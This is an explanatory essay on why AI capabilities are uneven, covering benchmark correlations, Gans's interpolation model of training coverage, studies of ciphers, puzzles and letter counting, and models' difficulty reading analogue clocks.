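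The six real systems, from Google and OpenAI, had very similar profiles. All six were strongest in language, social understanding and knowledge of facts. Their weakest abilities were planning, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight). Scores varied much less between systems than between abilities. The largest exception was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on the study's logarithmic scale and the next best system scored 2.37.

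If the finding holds more widely, somebody who knows where one language model is weak can make a good guess about where another is weak. The profile does not compare the systems with people, however. Prunty and colleagues had human abilities in mind when they wrote the levels, but they do not claim that a level corresponds to any particular share of the population. A level 3 question about hidden objects might be trivial for nearly everyone while a level 3 question about facts is hard. The profile shows that the systems are weaker at one than the other on this scale, but it does not show that people have a different pattern.

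The low points are also the least certain part of the profile, because the estimates for the three weakest abilities were strongly correlated with those for other abilities and the method could not separate them well. The average estimates range from 5.59 for factual knowledge to 0.29 for object permanence, but the raw results are much closer together. The systems correctly answered 59.0 percent of the questions that needed factual knowledge and 45.8 percent of those that needed object permanence. The six systems' profiles may also look more alike than they are, because several were small, cheap models and all of them took the same tests.

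### Why models can still share one ranking

Although AI capability is uneven, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI measured how closely benchmarks agree in ranking models, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories.

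Psychologists found the same pattern in people early in the twentieth century. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman explained this with a general factor he called g. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in this sense refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to how many abilities a person has.

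Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a general factor in AI models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. These included SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions (0.27), and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (0.30). Models that are better at difficult science therefore tend to be better at everyday reasoning too.

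These correlations don't contradict the evidence for uneven profiles, because they compare models with each other, while unevenness depends on how each model's results compare with people's.

| | Counting objects in a picture | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 55% | 70% |
| Model C | 70% | 90% |
| Typical person | 98% | 5% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, and the correlation between them is 1. A single number is enough to rank C above B and B above A. But every model scores lower on counting than on competition mathematics, while the person scores far higher on counting. The correlation doesn't show this because it measures each score against the models' average on that test. If every model scored another 20 points lower on counting, the correlation would still be 1.

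The similar profiles that Prunty and colleagues found would produce this pattern. If models have the same strengths and weaknesses and differ mainly in overall level, one number ranks them well, even when their weaknesses are very unlike human ones. A single number works less well when the ranking also includes people. In the example, the person is the best of the four at counting and the worst at mathematics, so no single number can rank that person correctly on both.

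The general factor may also be weaker than it looks. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher between benchmarks that cover several years of models, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its component analysis also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which could make the common pattern look stronger. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one other research group found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one, mainly because they tested different models on too narrow a range of benchmarks.

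Epoch AI found a second, smaller factor. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the factor "Claudiness". It was barely distinguishable from noise, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding and computer tasks.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but weak spots should shrink as models get better in a deep world, while in a contingent world each one remains until somebody works on it. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight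 evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's models did not become exceptional at mathematics without separate work on it.

### Whether profiles are levelling out

ARC-AGI-3 is the most dramatic example of a weak spot improving. People can solve all of its puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50 percent. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. But by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent on the neutral harness.

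A gap that looked like a basic limitation in spring had mostly closed by autumn. Some of it may remain, but the difference between 62.7 and 100 doesn't measure how much, because the 100 percent is the share of environments people can solve, whereas a model's score also depends on how many actions it needs. It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to other unfamiliar tasks. A public benchmark gives developers a target, and in Epoch AI's contingent world we would expect gaps to close when developers work on them.

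Other weak spots have lasted longer. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems get better at a task through experience, and the systems struggled to improve. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar gap a year earlier in GPT-5's ability to learn and retain new information, but the two tests are too different to show whether it had narrowed.

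A model's weak areas can also improve without catching up with its strong ones. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025, METR compared several fields and found that horizons were much shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software or mathematics, but were growing at broadly similar rates. When two horizons double equally often, the ratio between them stays the same. If a model's horizons in two fields grow from 1 and 50 minutes to 4 and 200 minutes, it can do much longer tasks in both, but one horizon is still fifty times as long as the other.

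Whether that counts as levelling out depends on the purpose. AI in the weaker field has gone from inadequate to adequate for a three-minute job, so the fifty-fold difference no longer matters to someone who needs only that. But it is not yet good enough in either field for someone who wants to hand over a full day's work.

The choice of tests also biases the measurement. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. Once models master one, researchers look for another that models fail. The best-known tests will therefore show large gaps at any given time, even if models have fewer weak spots than before. Following only old benchmarks creates the opposite bias, because developers have had years to work on them. To test fairly whether capabilities are becoming more even, researchers would choose a broad set of tasks in advance, keep it secret, and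 use it to measure several generations of models and the same group of people.

### The dispute over scale and simple errors

The blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued about the same issue in 2022, when OpenAI's leading language model was GPT-3. Marcus had published simple questions that such models answered badly, and he took the failures as evidence that they did not understand the world. Alexander responded that June with a post called *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, in which he pointed out that a larger model often correctly answered questions its predecessor had failed. He expected this to continue. Marcus thought correcting particular answers did not settle the matter, because new failures of the same sort kept appearing.

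In a passage quoted in an archive entry on *Gary Marcus*, Alexander conceded that people might have some kind of intelligence that GPT models lack. He and Marcus disagreed about whether that would matter if larger models stopped making the errors anyway.

The argument continued in the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, where one reader claimed that GPT could not tell what happens when somebody stirs a drink with a cigarette, because nobody had ever written about it. A reply gave a continuation in which the ash made some lemonade even more bitter and the narrator poured it away. This seemed sensible, but readers then noted that lemonade is sour rather than bitter, and that nobody had said the cigarette was lit. Whether a model is judged to have overcome an error evidently depends on how closely people examine the new answer.

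A published mistake is also a poor test of the next model, since its developers may have trained it on the correct answer. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones to guard against this. The question families in Kelly and colleagues' test serve much the same purpose.

Alexander's prediction about particular errors has held up well, as models now correctly answer most of the elementary questions people used to expose GPT-3's weaknesses. But the improvement doesn't show that size was responsible, because developers have also changed how they train models and given them time to reason before answering. Marcus was right that new foolish errors would keep appearing, although they have become rarer and harder to find. Their persistence doesn't establish his explanation, since a model's occasional failure on a question it usually gets right is weak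 evidence that it lacks the ability altogether.

One of the blog's readers went further than either of them and predicted that an AI good enough at language never to say anything dumb would find human conversation silly. This prediction anticipated the argument of *On Jaggedness*.

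## Gaps in what training covers

A system's weak spots may simply be the tasks its training covered thinly. Gans (2026) modeled this idea mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, wanted to know when people should rely on a system whose reliability varies from task to task in ways they can't see. He kept the system as simple as possible and did not try to reproduce how any real one works.

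### From known answers to errors

In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the distance between two tasks represents how different they are. Each task has one correct answer, which is a number. The correct answer follows a random walk along the line, so each small step changes it by a random amount, up or down, regardless of earlier steps. The average squared difference between two answers equals the distance between their tasks, so answers typically differ by about 1 for tasks one unit apart and by about 10 for tasks 100 units apart.

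The system has the correct answers to some tasks. These tasks lie at random along the line, with an average of λ (lambda) per unit of length. For any other task, the system interpolates by drawing a straight line between the known answers on either side and reading off the value in between. If the answers follow a random walk, no other method has a smaller average squared error.

For a task at x, between neighbouring known points at a and b, the variance of the error is:

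(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The formula comes from combining two estimates of the answer at x. One is the known answer at a, with variance x − a, and the other is the known answer at b, with variance b − x. The best weighted average of two independent estimates with variances v and w has variance vw / (v + w), and substituting x − a for v and b − x for w gives the formula.

In a gap eight units long, a task one unit from the end has two estimates with variances of 1 and 7, which combine to give a variance of 0.875. A task in the middle has two estimates with variances of 4, which combine to give 2. The error is zero at both ends of the gap and peaks halfway, at the point farthest from a known answer. The peak variance is a quarter of the gap's length, and the average variance is a sixth.

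The system's accuracy therefore varies along the line, even though the tasks are equally hard in themselves and the system makes the best possible use of what it knows.

### Why users meet the long gaps

Because the known points lie at random, some gaps are much longer than others. With λ known points per unit of length, the mean gap length is 1/λ, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task has a mean length of 2/λ.

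This is an example of the inspection paradox, which is familiar from bus stops. If buses come irregularly, someone who turns up at a random moment will probably arrive during one of the longer intervals, because these take up more of the day. In the same way, a long gap contains more tasks than a short one. The chance of landing in a gap is proportional to its length, so the mean length of the gap around a random task is:

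average of the squared lengths / average length

For randomly placed points, the average squared gap length is 2/λ², and dividing this by the average length, 1/λ, gives 2/λ. Measuring outward from a random task gives the same answer. The next known point to the right is 1/λ away on average, because the points were placed without regard to the task's position. The same is true to the left, so the two average distances add up to 2/λ.

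The average error variance within a gap is a sixth of the gap's length, so the average over all tasks is 1/(3λ). Using the mean gap length would give half that value.

Gans illustrates the effect with a bridge whose pylons stand for known answers. Its spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone who walks across spends 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who needs that average to be below 6 metres would wrongly trust the bridge if they relied on the engineer's figure.

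Users do better if they can see where the gaps in training are, because they can then rely on the system where the gaps are small and avoid it where they are large. Gans's formulas show that when relying on the system for every task brings no benefit on average, a user who can see accurately how uncertain each answer is, and uses only the sufficiently certain ones, still gets about a third of the benefit that flawless answers would bring.

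### What denser coverage changes

Gans treats scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data, as an increase in λ. Doubling the density of pylons halves every span:

| | Original bridge | Twice as many pylons |
|---|---|---|
| Spans | 2 m and 8 m | 1 m and 4 m |
| Average span | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| Average span experienced | 6.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Experienced average ÷ ordinary average | 1.36 | 1.36 |
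| Share of the walk on long spans | 80% | 80% |

The errors are smaller everywhere, but their relative unevenness has not changed. The same holds for randomly placed points. At any density, the standard deviation of the gap lengths equals their mean, and a random task falls in a gap that averages twice the mean length. Gans suggests that this helps explain why benchmark scores improve while surprising failures persist.

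The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because in this model large errors become rare faster than the average error falls. Suppose a user cannot accept answers from any gap more than three times as long as the original mean. At first, 20 percent of tasks lie in such gaps. Doubling the density halves the average error but cuts that share to 1.7 percent. On the bridge, doubling the pylons leaves no span longer than 4 metres, so the walker with the 6-metre limit can now cross safely.

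Random placement alone therefore doesn't explain why a very capable system still fails at easy tasks after years of scaling. For that to happen, some regions would have to stay sparse while others filled up. Gans mentions an extension in which the density varies along the line and some regions stay hard even for a very large system. This version seems closer to real training material, which contains far more text about some subjects than about others.

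### How far the model fits real systems

Real tasks can differ in subject, length, wording and much else at once, so a line represents them poorly. Gans uses a single dimension because it allows exact formulas. He argues that the inspection paradox still holds in more dimensions, where the known points divide the space into cells and a random task is more likely to fall in a large cell than a small one. The formula for the error is harder to extend because it depends on the line and the random walk.

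A more serious problem is that there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two real tasks. In the model, λ can stand for more training data, more weights, better document retrieval or extra training in one field. Almost any improvement then counts as denser coverage, and any failure can be explained afterwards by saying that the task must have been in a gap. Prediction requires a measure of coverage that does not depend on the system's results.

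The model is also idealised in that the system is always right at known points and interpolates perfectly between them. A real network can be wrong about something that appeared in its training material, and it may handle a new question badly even when it has learned everything needed to answer it.

The inspection paradox compares an average over spans, 5 metres, with an average over steps, 6.8 metres. A benchmark's tasks correspond to steps. If its tasks are sampled in the same way as users' tasks, they will fall in long gaps as often as users' tasks do, and the average error will be the same. Similarly, a tester who stood at random places on the bridge would get 6.8 metres. The paradox therefore doesn't prove that benchmarks overstate AI performance. Gans notes that the result depends on whether an evaluation samples evenly or favours regions that training covered densely.

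### Benchmarks and an organisation's own tasks

A benchmark can mislead when its mix of tasks differs from the user's. According to *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the loss from errors is greater in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most, relative to the benchmark's mix, are the ones the system handles worst. The comparison is relative because a difficult task that is common in both raises both losses.

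A benchmark can overstate or understate a system's error rate at a firm that handles a different mix of tasks. In a made-up example, a system makes errors on 2 percent of letters and 20 percent of invoices, so its error rate is 11 percent on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. The rate would be 18.2 percent at a firm whose work is nine-tenths invoices and 3.8 percent at one whose work is nine-tenths letters. The 1,000-task example avoided this issue by giving the person and the machine the same fixed set of tasks.

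Gans recommends that providers report performance by category of task, so that organisations can reweight the scores for their own work. An organisation can also audit its mix of tasks before committing to a system. The advice is sensible, but reweighting is reliable only if accuracy is roughly even within each category. If a system reads printed invoices well and handwritten ones badly, a single score for invoices can overstate its accuracy for an organisation that receives mostly handwritten ones.

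### Common and rare versions of the same task

Gans's model assumes that accuracy rises with coverage. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the first evidence that this is true of language models. Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it, as a language model does when it is pretrained to predict the next word of internet text. The researchers reasoned that a model trained this way should do better on tasks that appear often in that text, and on questions whose answers are likely pieces of text, even when the correct answer doesn't depend on likelihood.

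One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". There are 25 possible shifts, and a person who can undo one can undo them all by changing how far they count. But when the researchers searched a large collection of web text, they found shifts of 1, 3 and 13 most often. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

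The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift. The prompt named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It got less than 3 percent right with every other shift, including 2 percent with a shift of 2.

That last result supports the link between coverage and accuracy but fits poorly with the picture of a line. A shift of 2 lies between two shifts that GPT-4 handled well, so interpolation should have worked. Gans's model can still explain the result if a shift of 2 is far from the others by whatever measure of distance affects the network's accuracy, but nobody could have known that distance without running the test.

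GPT-4 put lists of words into alphabetical order correctly 80 percent of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32 percent of the time. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in the web text as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. Sorting numbers served as a control, because mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82 percent on ascending order and 80 percent on descending order, so it had no general difficulty with sorting backwards. In a separate test, it spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 words correctly, which suggests that it did not fail at the ciphers because it didn't know which letters a word contains.

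Accuracy depended on how likely the answer was as well as on the task. McCoy and colleagues tested the shift of 13 on sentences from a news site, on versions with some words replaced by improbable ones, and on versions whose words were also shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones, although decoding works letter by letter and does not depend on meaning. When it made mistakes, it often replaced an unlikely correct answer with more likely text. For instance, it changed "Copyright Users" to "Prophetic Users" in one sentence.

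The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule. The best answer to a prompt is the one that maximises:

probability of the prompt given the answer × probability of the answer

In a cipher, only one sentence fits the coded message, so the first factor should be enough to identify it. But a network estimates that factor imperfectly, so several sentences remain plausible, and the second factor then favours the most ordinary of them. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave like a system that does this calculation, not that it actually does the calculation.

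A study from the same period by Wu and colleagues, which McCoy and colleagues cite, similarly found that models were worse at working out the result of Python code under the unusual rule that counting starts from 1 instead of 0. The two studies used different tasks, which makes their shared finding more convincing.

Neither group changed the training material, so the link between frequency and accuracy is only a correlation. The web text was also a stand-in for OpenAI's training data, which may have a different mix. A different mix might explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 was by far the most common in the web text.

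### What reasoning models changed

These results came from models that answered straight away. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and found that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had gone. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy, and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 percent. GPT-4 had scored 76 and 3 percent.

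Scores close to 100 percent can hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. They gave the model lists in which every word began with the letter i, so it had to compare later letters too. The model did clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order on these lists. In the cipher test, its accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely.

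OpenAI did not show users o1-preview's reasoning, but it did report how many tokens the reasoning used. The model used far more of them for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right. Rare tasks still took it more work, and the extra reasoning made up for much of its lack of practice. A user who saw only the answers would no longer notice the weakness, though the extra reasoning took more time and money.

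o1-preview is now two years old, and its results should not stand in for those of current models. There is some more recent evidence that unfamiliar tasks pull models towards familiar ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the ARC Prize Foundation's analysis of 160 attempts at ARC-AGI-3 by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger. GPT-5.5 decided that one environment might be Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and a wall of bricks, when it was really about combining keys.

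The models' written reasoning shows the mistaken comparison, so it is better evidence than a wrong answer alone. The reasoning doesn't show that the comparison came from how often those games appear in the training material, though that is a natural guess. The weakness also wasn't permanent, since GPT-6 Astra did far better on the same benchmark within months.

### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

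Outsiders cannot inspect all of a commercial model's training data, but they can train a small model on data they choose. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, did this with the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order.

Bhatia represented the puzzle as a small language. Each "sentence" starts with 16 tokens that describe the starting board, continues with one token for each tile moved, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, producing a million sentences. Bhatia then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on these sentences alone to predict the next token.

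The trained model solved 99.9 percent of random boards. In a test on 3,000 of them, it reproduced the teaching program's moves on 2,996, solved two more by another route and failed on two. It could not have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a stuck tile. It also failed when the board was already solved and the right response was to stop. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

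The explanation is that easy boards are rare. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably contain none. The starting boards therefore included almost no easy puzzles, but many of the hard ones that people struggle with.

The training material did include nearly solved positions. Every solution passes through one just before its last move, so the model had seen a million of them. But those positions all resulted from earlier moves, and the model almost certainly never saw one written out as a starting board. To a person, these are the same position and call for the same move, but they were different for this model because the text leading up to the move was different. Training can therefore cover the substance of a question thoroughly and still miss some of the forms the question can take.

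The example also shows how an accurate average can hide a complete failure. A test of 3,000 random boards would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including even one board within 20 moves of the solution. The 99.9 percent figure is correct for random boards, and testing more of them would hardly ever reveal the problem. But the model would be useless to someone who wanted help with the last few moves of a puzzle.

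### Low average error with large exceptions

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, preprint, October 2026) studied small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward from earlier steps. Its findings suggest a more complicated explanation than missing coverage alone, which the puzzle makes seem sufficient.

The networks received a series of boards, each with four weights distributed over five slots. Only the total in the first slot determined whether a board was low, neutral or high. A high board turned a hidden setting on, a low board turned it off, and a neutral board left it alone. With the setting on, the next board had a 50 percent chance of being high and a 25 percent chance each of being low or neutral. With it off, the chances for high and low were swapped. The networks had to predict these chances. After a run of neutral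 boards, this required keeping track of the last board that was not neutral.

On ordinary sequences, the networks were nearly perfect. Their predicted chances differed from the true ones by at most 0.0003 bits on average, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that uses the current board but ignores the history. Tsiokos then constructed 576 histories that each started with a low or a high board and continued with up to eight neutral ones. On the worst of these, the networks' error was about 0.25 on a different scale, half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true chances. Having the hidden setting the wrong way round would produce an equally large error.

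The two results are compatible because long neutral runs are rare. Each board has a one-in-four chance of being neutral, so eight neutral boards in a row follow a given board about once in 65,000 times. Such runs have almost no effect on an average over ordinary sequences.

Missing coverage does not seem to be the whole explanation. In a later study, Tsiokos added long histories to the training, and the errors on them were smaller, though other parts of the training had changed too. But none of the nine networks that learned from the boards alone met his standard for reliability, and some of their errors still reached 0.172. Many of the remaining errors came from boards whose first-slot total was close to a cutoff between categories. Training networks more on those boards did not reliably help.

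Other changes helped without changing the training sequences. Tsiokos trained networks to report the total in each slot as well as predict the next board. In one version, the part of the network that made the prediction did not receive those totals, and three networks misread the category of 331, 725 and 637 boards out of 24,435. When he connected the totals to the prediction, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39. The unconnected networks had mostly worked out the right totals but made too little use of them in their predictions.

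The format of the information also mattered. Tsiokos gave some networks the exact totals. Three networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, but 317, 121 and 10 when the totals were given as fractions.

Further training could also destroy an ability. Tsiokos started with a network that calculated the totals correctly for all 1,555 short sequences in a test, then trained it further on prediction alone. In each of three runs, a single adjustment of the weights reduced the number it got right, to 393, 5 and 518. This cannot happen in Gans's model, where extra known points can reduce the error on a task but never increase it. Tsiokos concludes that coverage is one cause of the uneven results but does not explain all of them, and his comparisons support this for these networks.

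Neither of these small experiments establishes why large models make foolish errors. Tsiokos's networks had about 40,000 weights, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's, and he trained only three of each kind on a single invented task. He did not find the cause of some of their failures. Bhatia's model was trained only on puzzle solutions, whereas a commercial model is also trained on explanations of puzzles and later trained with rewards for correct answers. The failures resemble those of large models on Google DeepMind's simplified puzzles, but similar failures can have different causes. To show that coverage was responsible in a large model, researchers would have to train two copies that differed only in how often one task appeared in the training data, then compare them on that task.

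## How input format and training rewards favour some tasks

Weak spots can come from the input format and training rewards as well as from the training material. A model receives words and pictures in a converted form, which can hide details that a question depends on. Later training rewards some skills much more than others.

### From a word to a miscount

In 2024, chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which has three. The usual explanation is tokenisation, which splits text into chunks called tokens before it reaches the network.

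*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) describes tokens as a compromise between whole words, which are too numerous for a model to choose among efficiently, and single letters, which would require far more predictions for the same text. Most models use byte-pair encoding. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this method learns tokens from how often they occur. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text and joins it into a new token. After thousands of repetitions, common words are single tokens and rarer ones consist of several.

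GPT-4o's software splits "strawberry" into three tokens, "st", "raw" and "berry", and replaces each with an identification number. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model can learn that only from other text, such as passages that spell words out. To count the r's in "strawberry", it must then add up those in the three tokens (0 + 1 + 2 = 3).

Tokenisation makes letter counting harder, but *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that it is always possible in principle. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens, and because the vocabulary is finite, a model could store the count of every letter in every token. GPT-4's near-perfect score on McCoy and colleagues' spelling test showed that models do learn a lot about spelling.

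### How much tokenisation explains

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words. The best, GPT-4o, got 17 percent of the words wrong. A word's frequency made almost no difference, unlike in the cipher tests. Repeated letters mattered most. The correlation between errors and the number of repeats in a word ranged from 0.45 to 0.72 across the models, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models could recognise letters but not count them, and that tokenisation was not the fundamental problem.

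Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, also found that the number of tokens had little to do with counting errors. Tokens mattered more when models had to find where a letter appeared, and models did worse at this when the letter was inside a long token. Seven models averaged 77.3 percent at counting a given letter but only 32.4 percent at finding the position of its last occurrence.

Comparisons between words don't show how well the same model would count if it received letters, because every word had gone through a tokeniser. Two other studies changed the input. *See the Text* (2025) gave a small model words either as ordinary text or as pictures of text, and its accuracy at counting letters was 58.0 percent with text and 63.8 percent with pictures. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) gave models words split into one token per letter, and the models did no better or did worse. This is weaker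 evidence against the tokenisation explanation than it seems, because a model trained on few words in this form may handle them badly.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave eight publicly downloadable models simple tasks, such as counting characters, on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. Of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference, 23 favoured the random strings, even though real words are more familiar. Tokenisers break random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2, so less is hidden inside each token. Another 172 comparisons showed no clear difference, so tokenisation is probably one cause among several.

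"Strawberry" combines both difficulties, because its r's are hidden inside tokens and there are three of them to count. Some small models seem not to count at all. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), versions of Gemma and Qwen mostly answered "1" regardless of the word, and their accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

### Spelling it out and running code

A model that reasons step by step can write a word out one letter at a time. Each letter then becomes a separate token in the text the model is continuing, and the model can put a running count beside each one.

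A model can count a word's letters by spelling it out, but only if it spells and counts correctly. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) includes an attempt in which a model first said that "strawberry" has eight letters. It then left out the y and counted nine, spelled the word correctly and counted ten, and went back to trying to explain why the total wasn't eight.

In Larni and colleagues' test, models without reasoning gave the right length for 46.2 percent of the English words that took up six or more tokens. Models with reasoning did so for 75 percent, but the two groups included different models, so reasoning was not the only difference. Reasoning can also lower accuracy, as it did when the model Qwen3.6-27B was tested on recognising palindromes and scored 95.2 percent without reasoning and 88.6 percent with it.

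Running code is more dependable, because a one-line program counts letters exactly. The model only has to copy the word correctly and report the result. Its main difficulty is then recognising when a question that looks trivial calls for a tool.

Karpathy's example of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger is harder to explain, because we can't tell from the wrong answer how a model arrived at it. One conjecture is that models compared the tokens after the decimal point and chose 11 over 9. Another is that they followed the pattern of software versions and book sections, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. Telling a model that both numbers are lengths in metres should help if the second conjecture is right, but not if the first is. Writing the numbers as 9.11 and 9.90 should help in either case, so a model that does this while working step by step could correct its answer without revealing the cause of the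 error.

### Reading a clock

A model also receives pictures in converted form. Typically, software cuts the picture into small squares, and a network turns each square into a list of numbers that the language model processes along with the text. To read an analogue clock, the model has to find the hands, tell them apart, judge their directions and work out the time.

Alek Safar created ClockBench in 2025 to test this. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, he drew 180 clocks, five in each of 36 designs. Some have Roman numerals, mirrored layouts or colourful backgrounds, and 37 show impossible times that the model should reject. Four questions about each clock require the model to read the time, use it in a calculation, work out the result of turning a hand and convert the time to another zone. Safar kept the full set private so that developers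 could not train on it.

Five people read 89.1 percent of the clocks correctly, while the best of the 11 models tested at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3 percent correctly. When models read a clock correctly, they almost always got the other three questions right, so the difficulty was in reading the image rather than doing the arithmetic.

The models' errors were also much larger. People were typically off by 3 minutes, the best model by an hour, and the weakest models by about three hours. Guessing at random would typically give a three-hour error, because a random time on a 12-hour dial is equally likely to be wrong by any amount from zero to six hours.

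Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used ClockBench, a clock-reading test, as an example of jagged intelligence. Its summary says the top model read 50.1 percent of clocks correctly, compared with 90.1 percent for people. The chapter itself gives the model's score as 50.6 percent and identifies it as GPT-5.4 High, tested in March 2026. Illingworth's newsletter post *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026), citing the ClockBench leaderboard, reports that by September GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7 percent at its Max setting and the human figure was 90.7 percent.

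Better models may not account for the whole rise, because the benchmark has changed since its launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 percent at launch but has 18.9 percent on the later leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. People also miss about one clock in ten, so some of the models' errors are on clocks that are hard for anyone.

Clock reading varies much more between models than the abilities that Prunty and colleagues measured. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, but according to Stanford HAI it read only 8.9 percent of the clocks correctly. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. On the ClockBench leaderboard, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4 percent and the reasoning version 14.4 percent. The two versions also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But reasoning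 might fail here because if the model misjudges the position of a hand, even correct arithmetic will give the wrong time.

### Why models misread dials

The pictures that models learn from partly explain their errors. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested models on photographs of real clocks, excluding any that showed 10:10. GPT-5 still answered "10:10" for more than 20 percent of them. Advertisers like to photograph clocks at that time because it looks attractive, so it is probably common in training data. This explains why a model defaults to 10:10, but not why it fails to read the hands.

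A study in *IEEE Internet Computing* examined how models read clocks. Stanford HAI reports that when a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging which way they pointed. Confusing the hands can itself cause a large error, since three o'clock then reads as about a quarter past twelve, which is 2 hours and 45 minutes off. The researchers concluded that the difficulty came less from the training data than from combining several visual cues.

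*State Beyond Appearance* (Hu et al., 2026) traces the problem to the numbers a network computes from a picture. Those numbers should be similar for two dials that show the same reading, even if the dials look different. A network that instead groups dials by appearance could do well on familiar designs and fail on new ones.

Safar suggested that it may be hard to describe a clock face in words. Stanford HAI describes an earlier test that fits this idea, in which OpenAI's o1 scored 80 percent on questions about a picture of a yearly calendar but under 5 percent at reading clocks. A calendar's printed words and numbers are easy to put into text, and a model can sometimes work out a date without using the picture, whereas a clock shows the time only through the lengths and angles of its hands.

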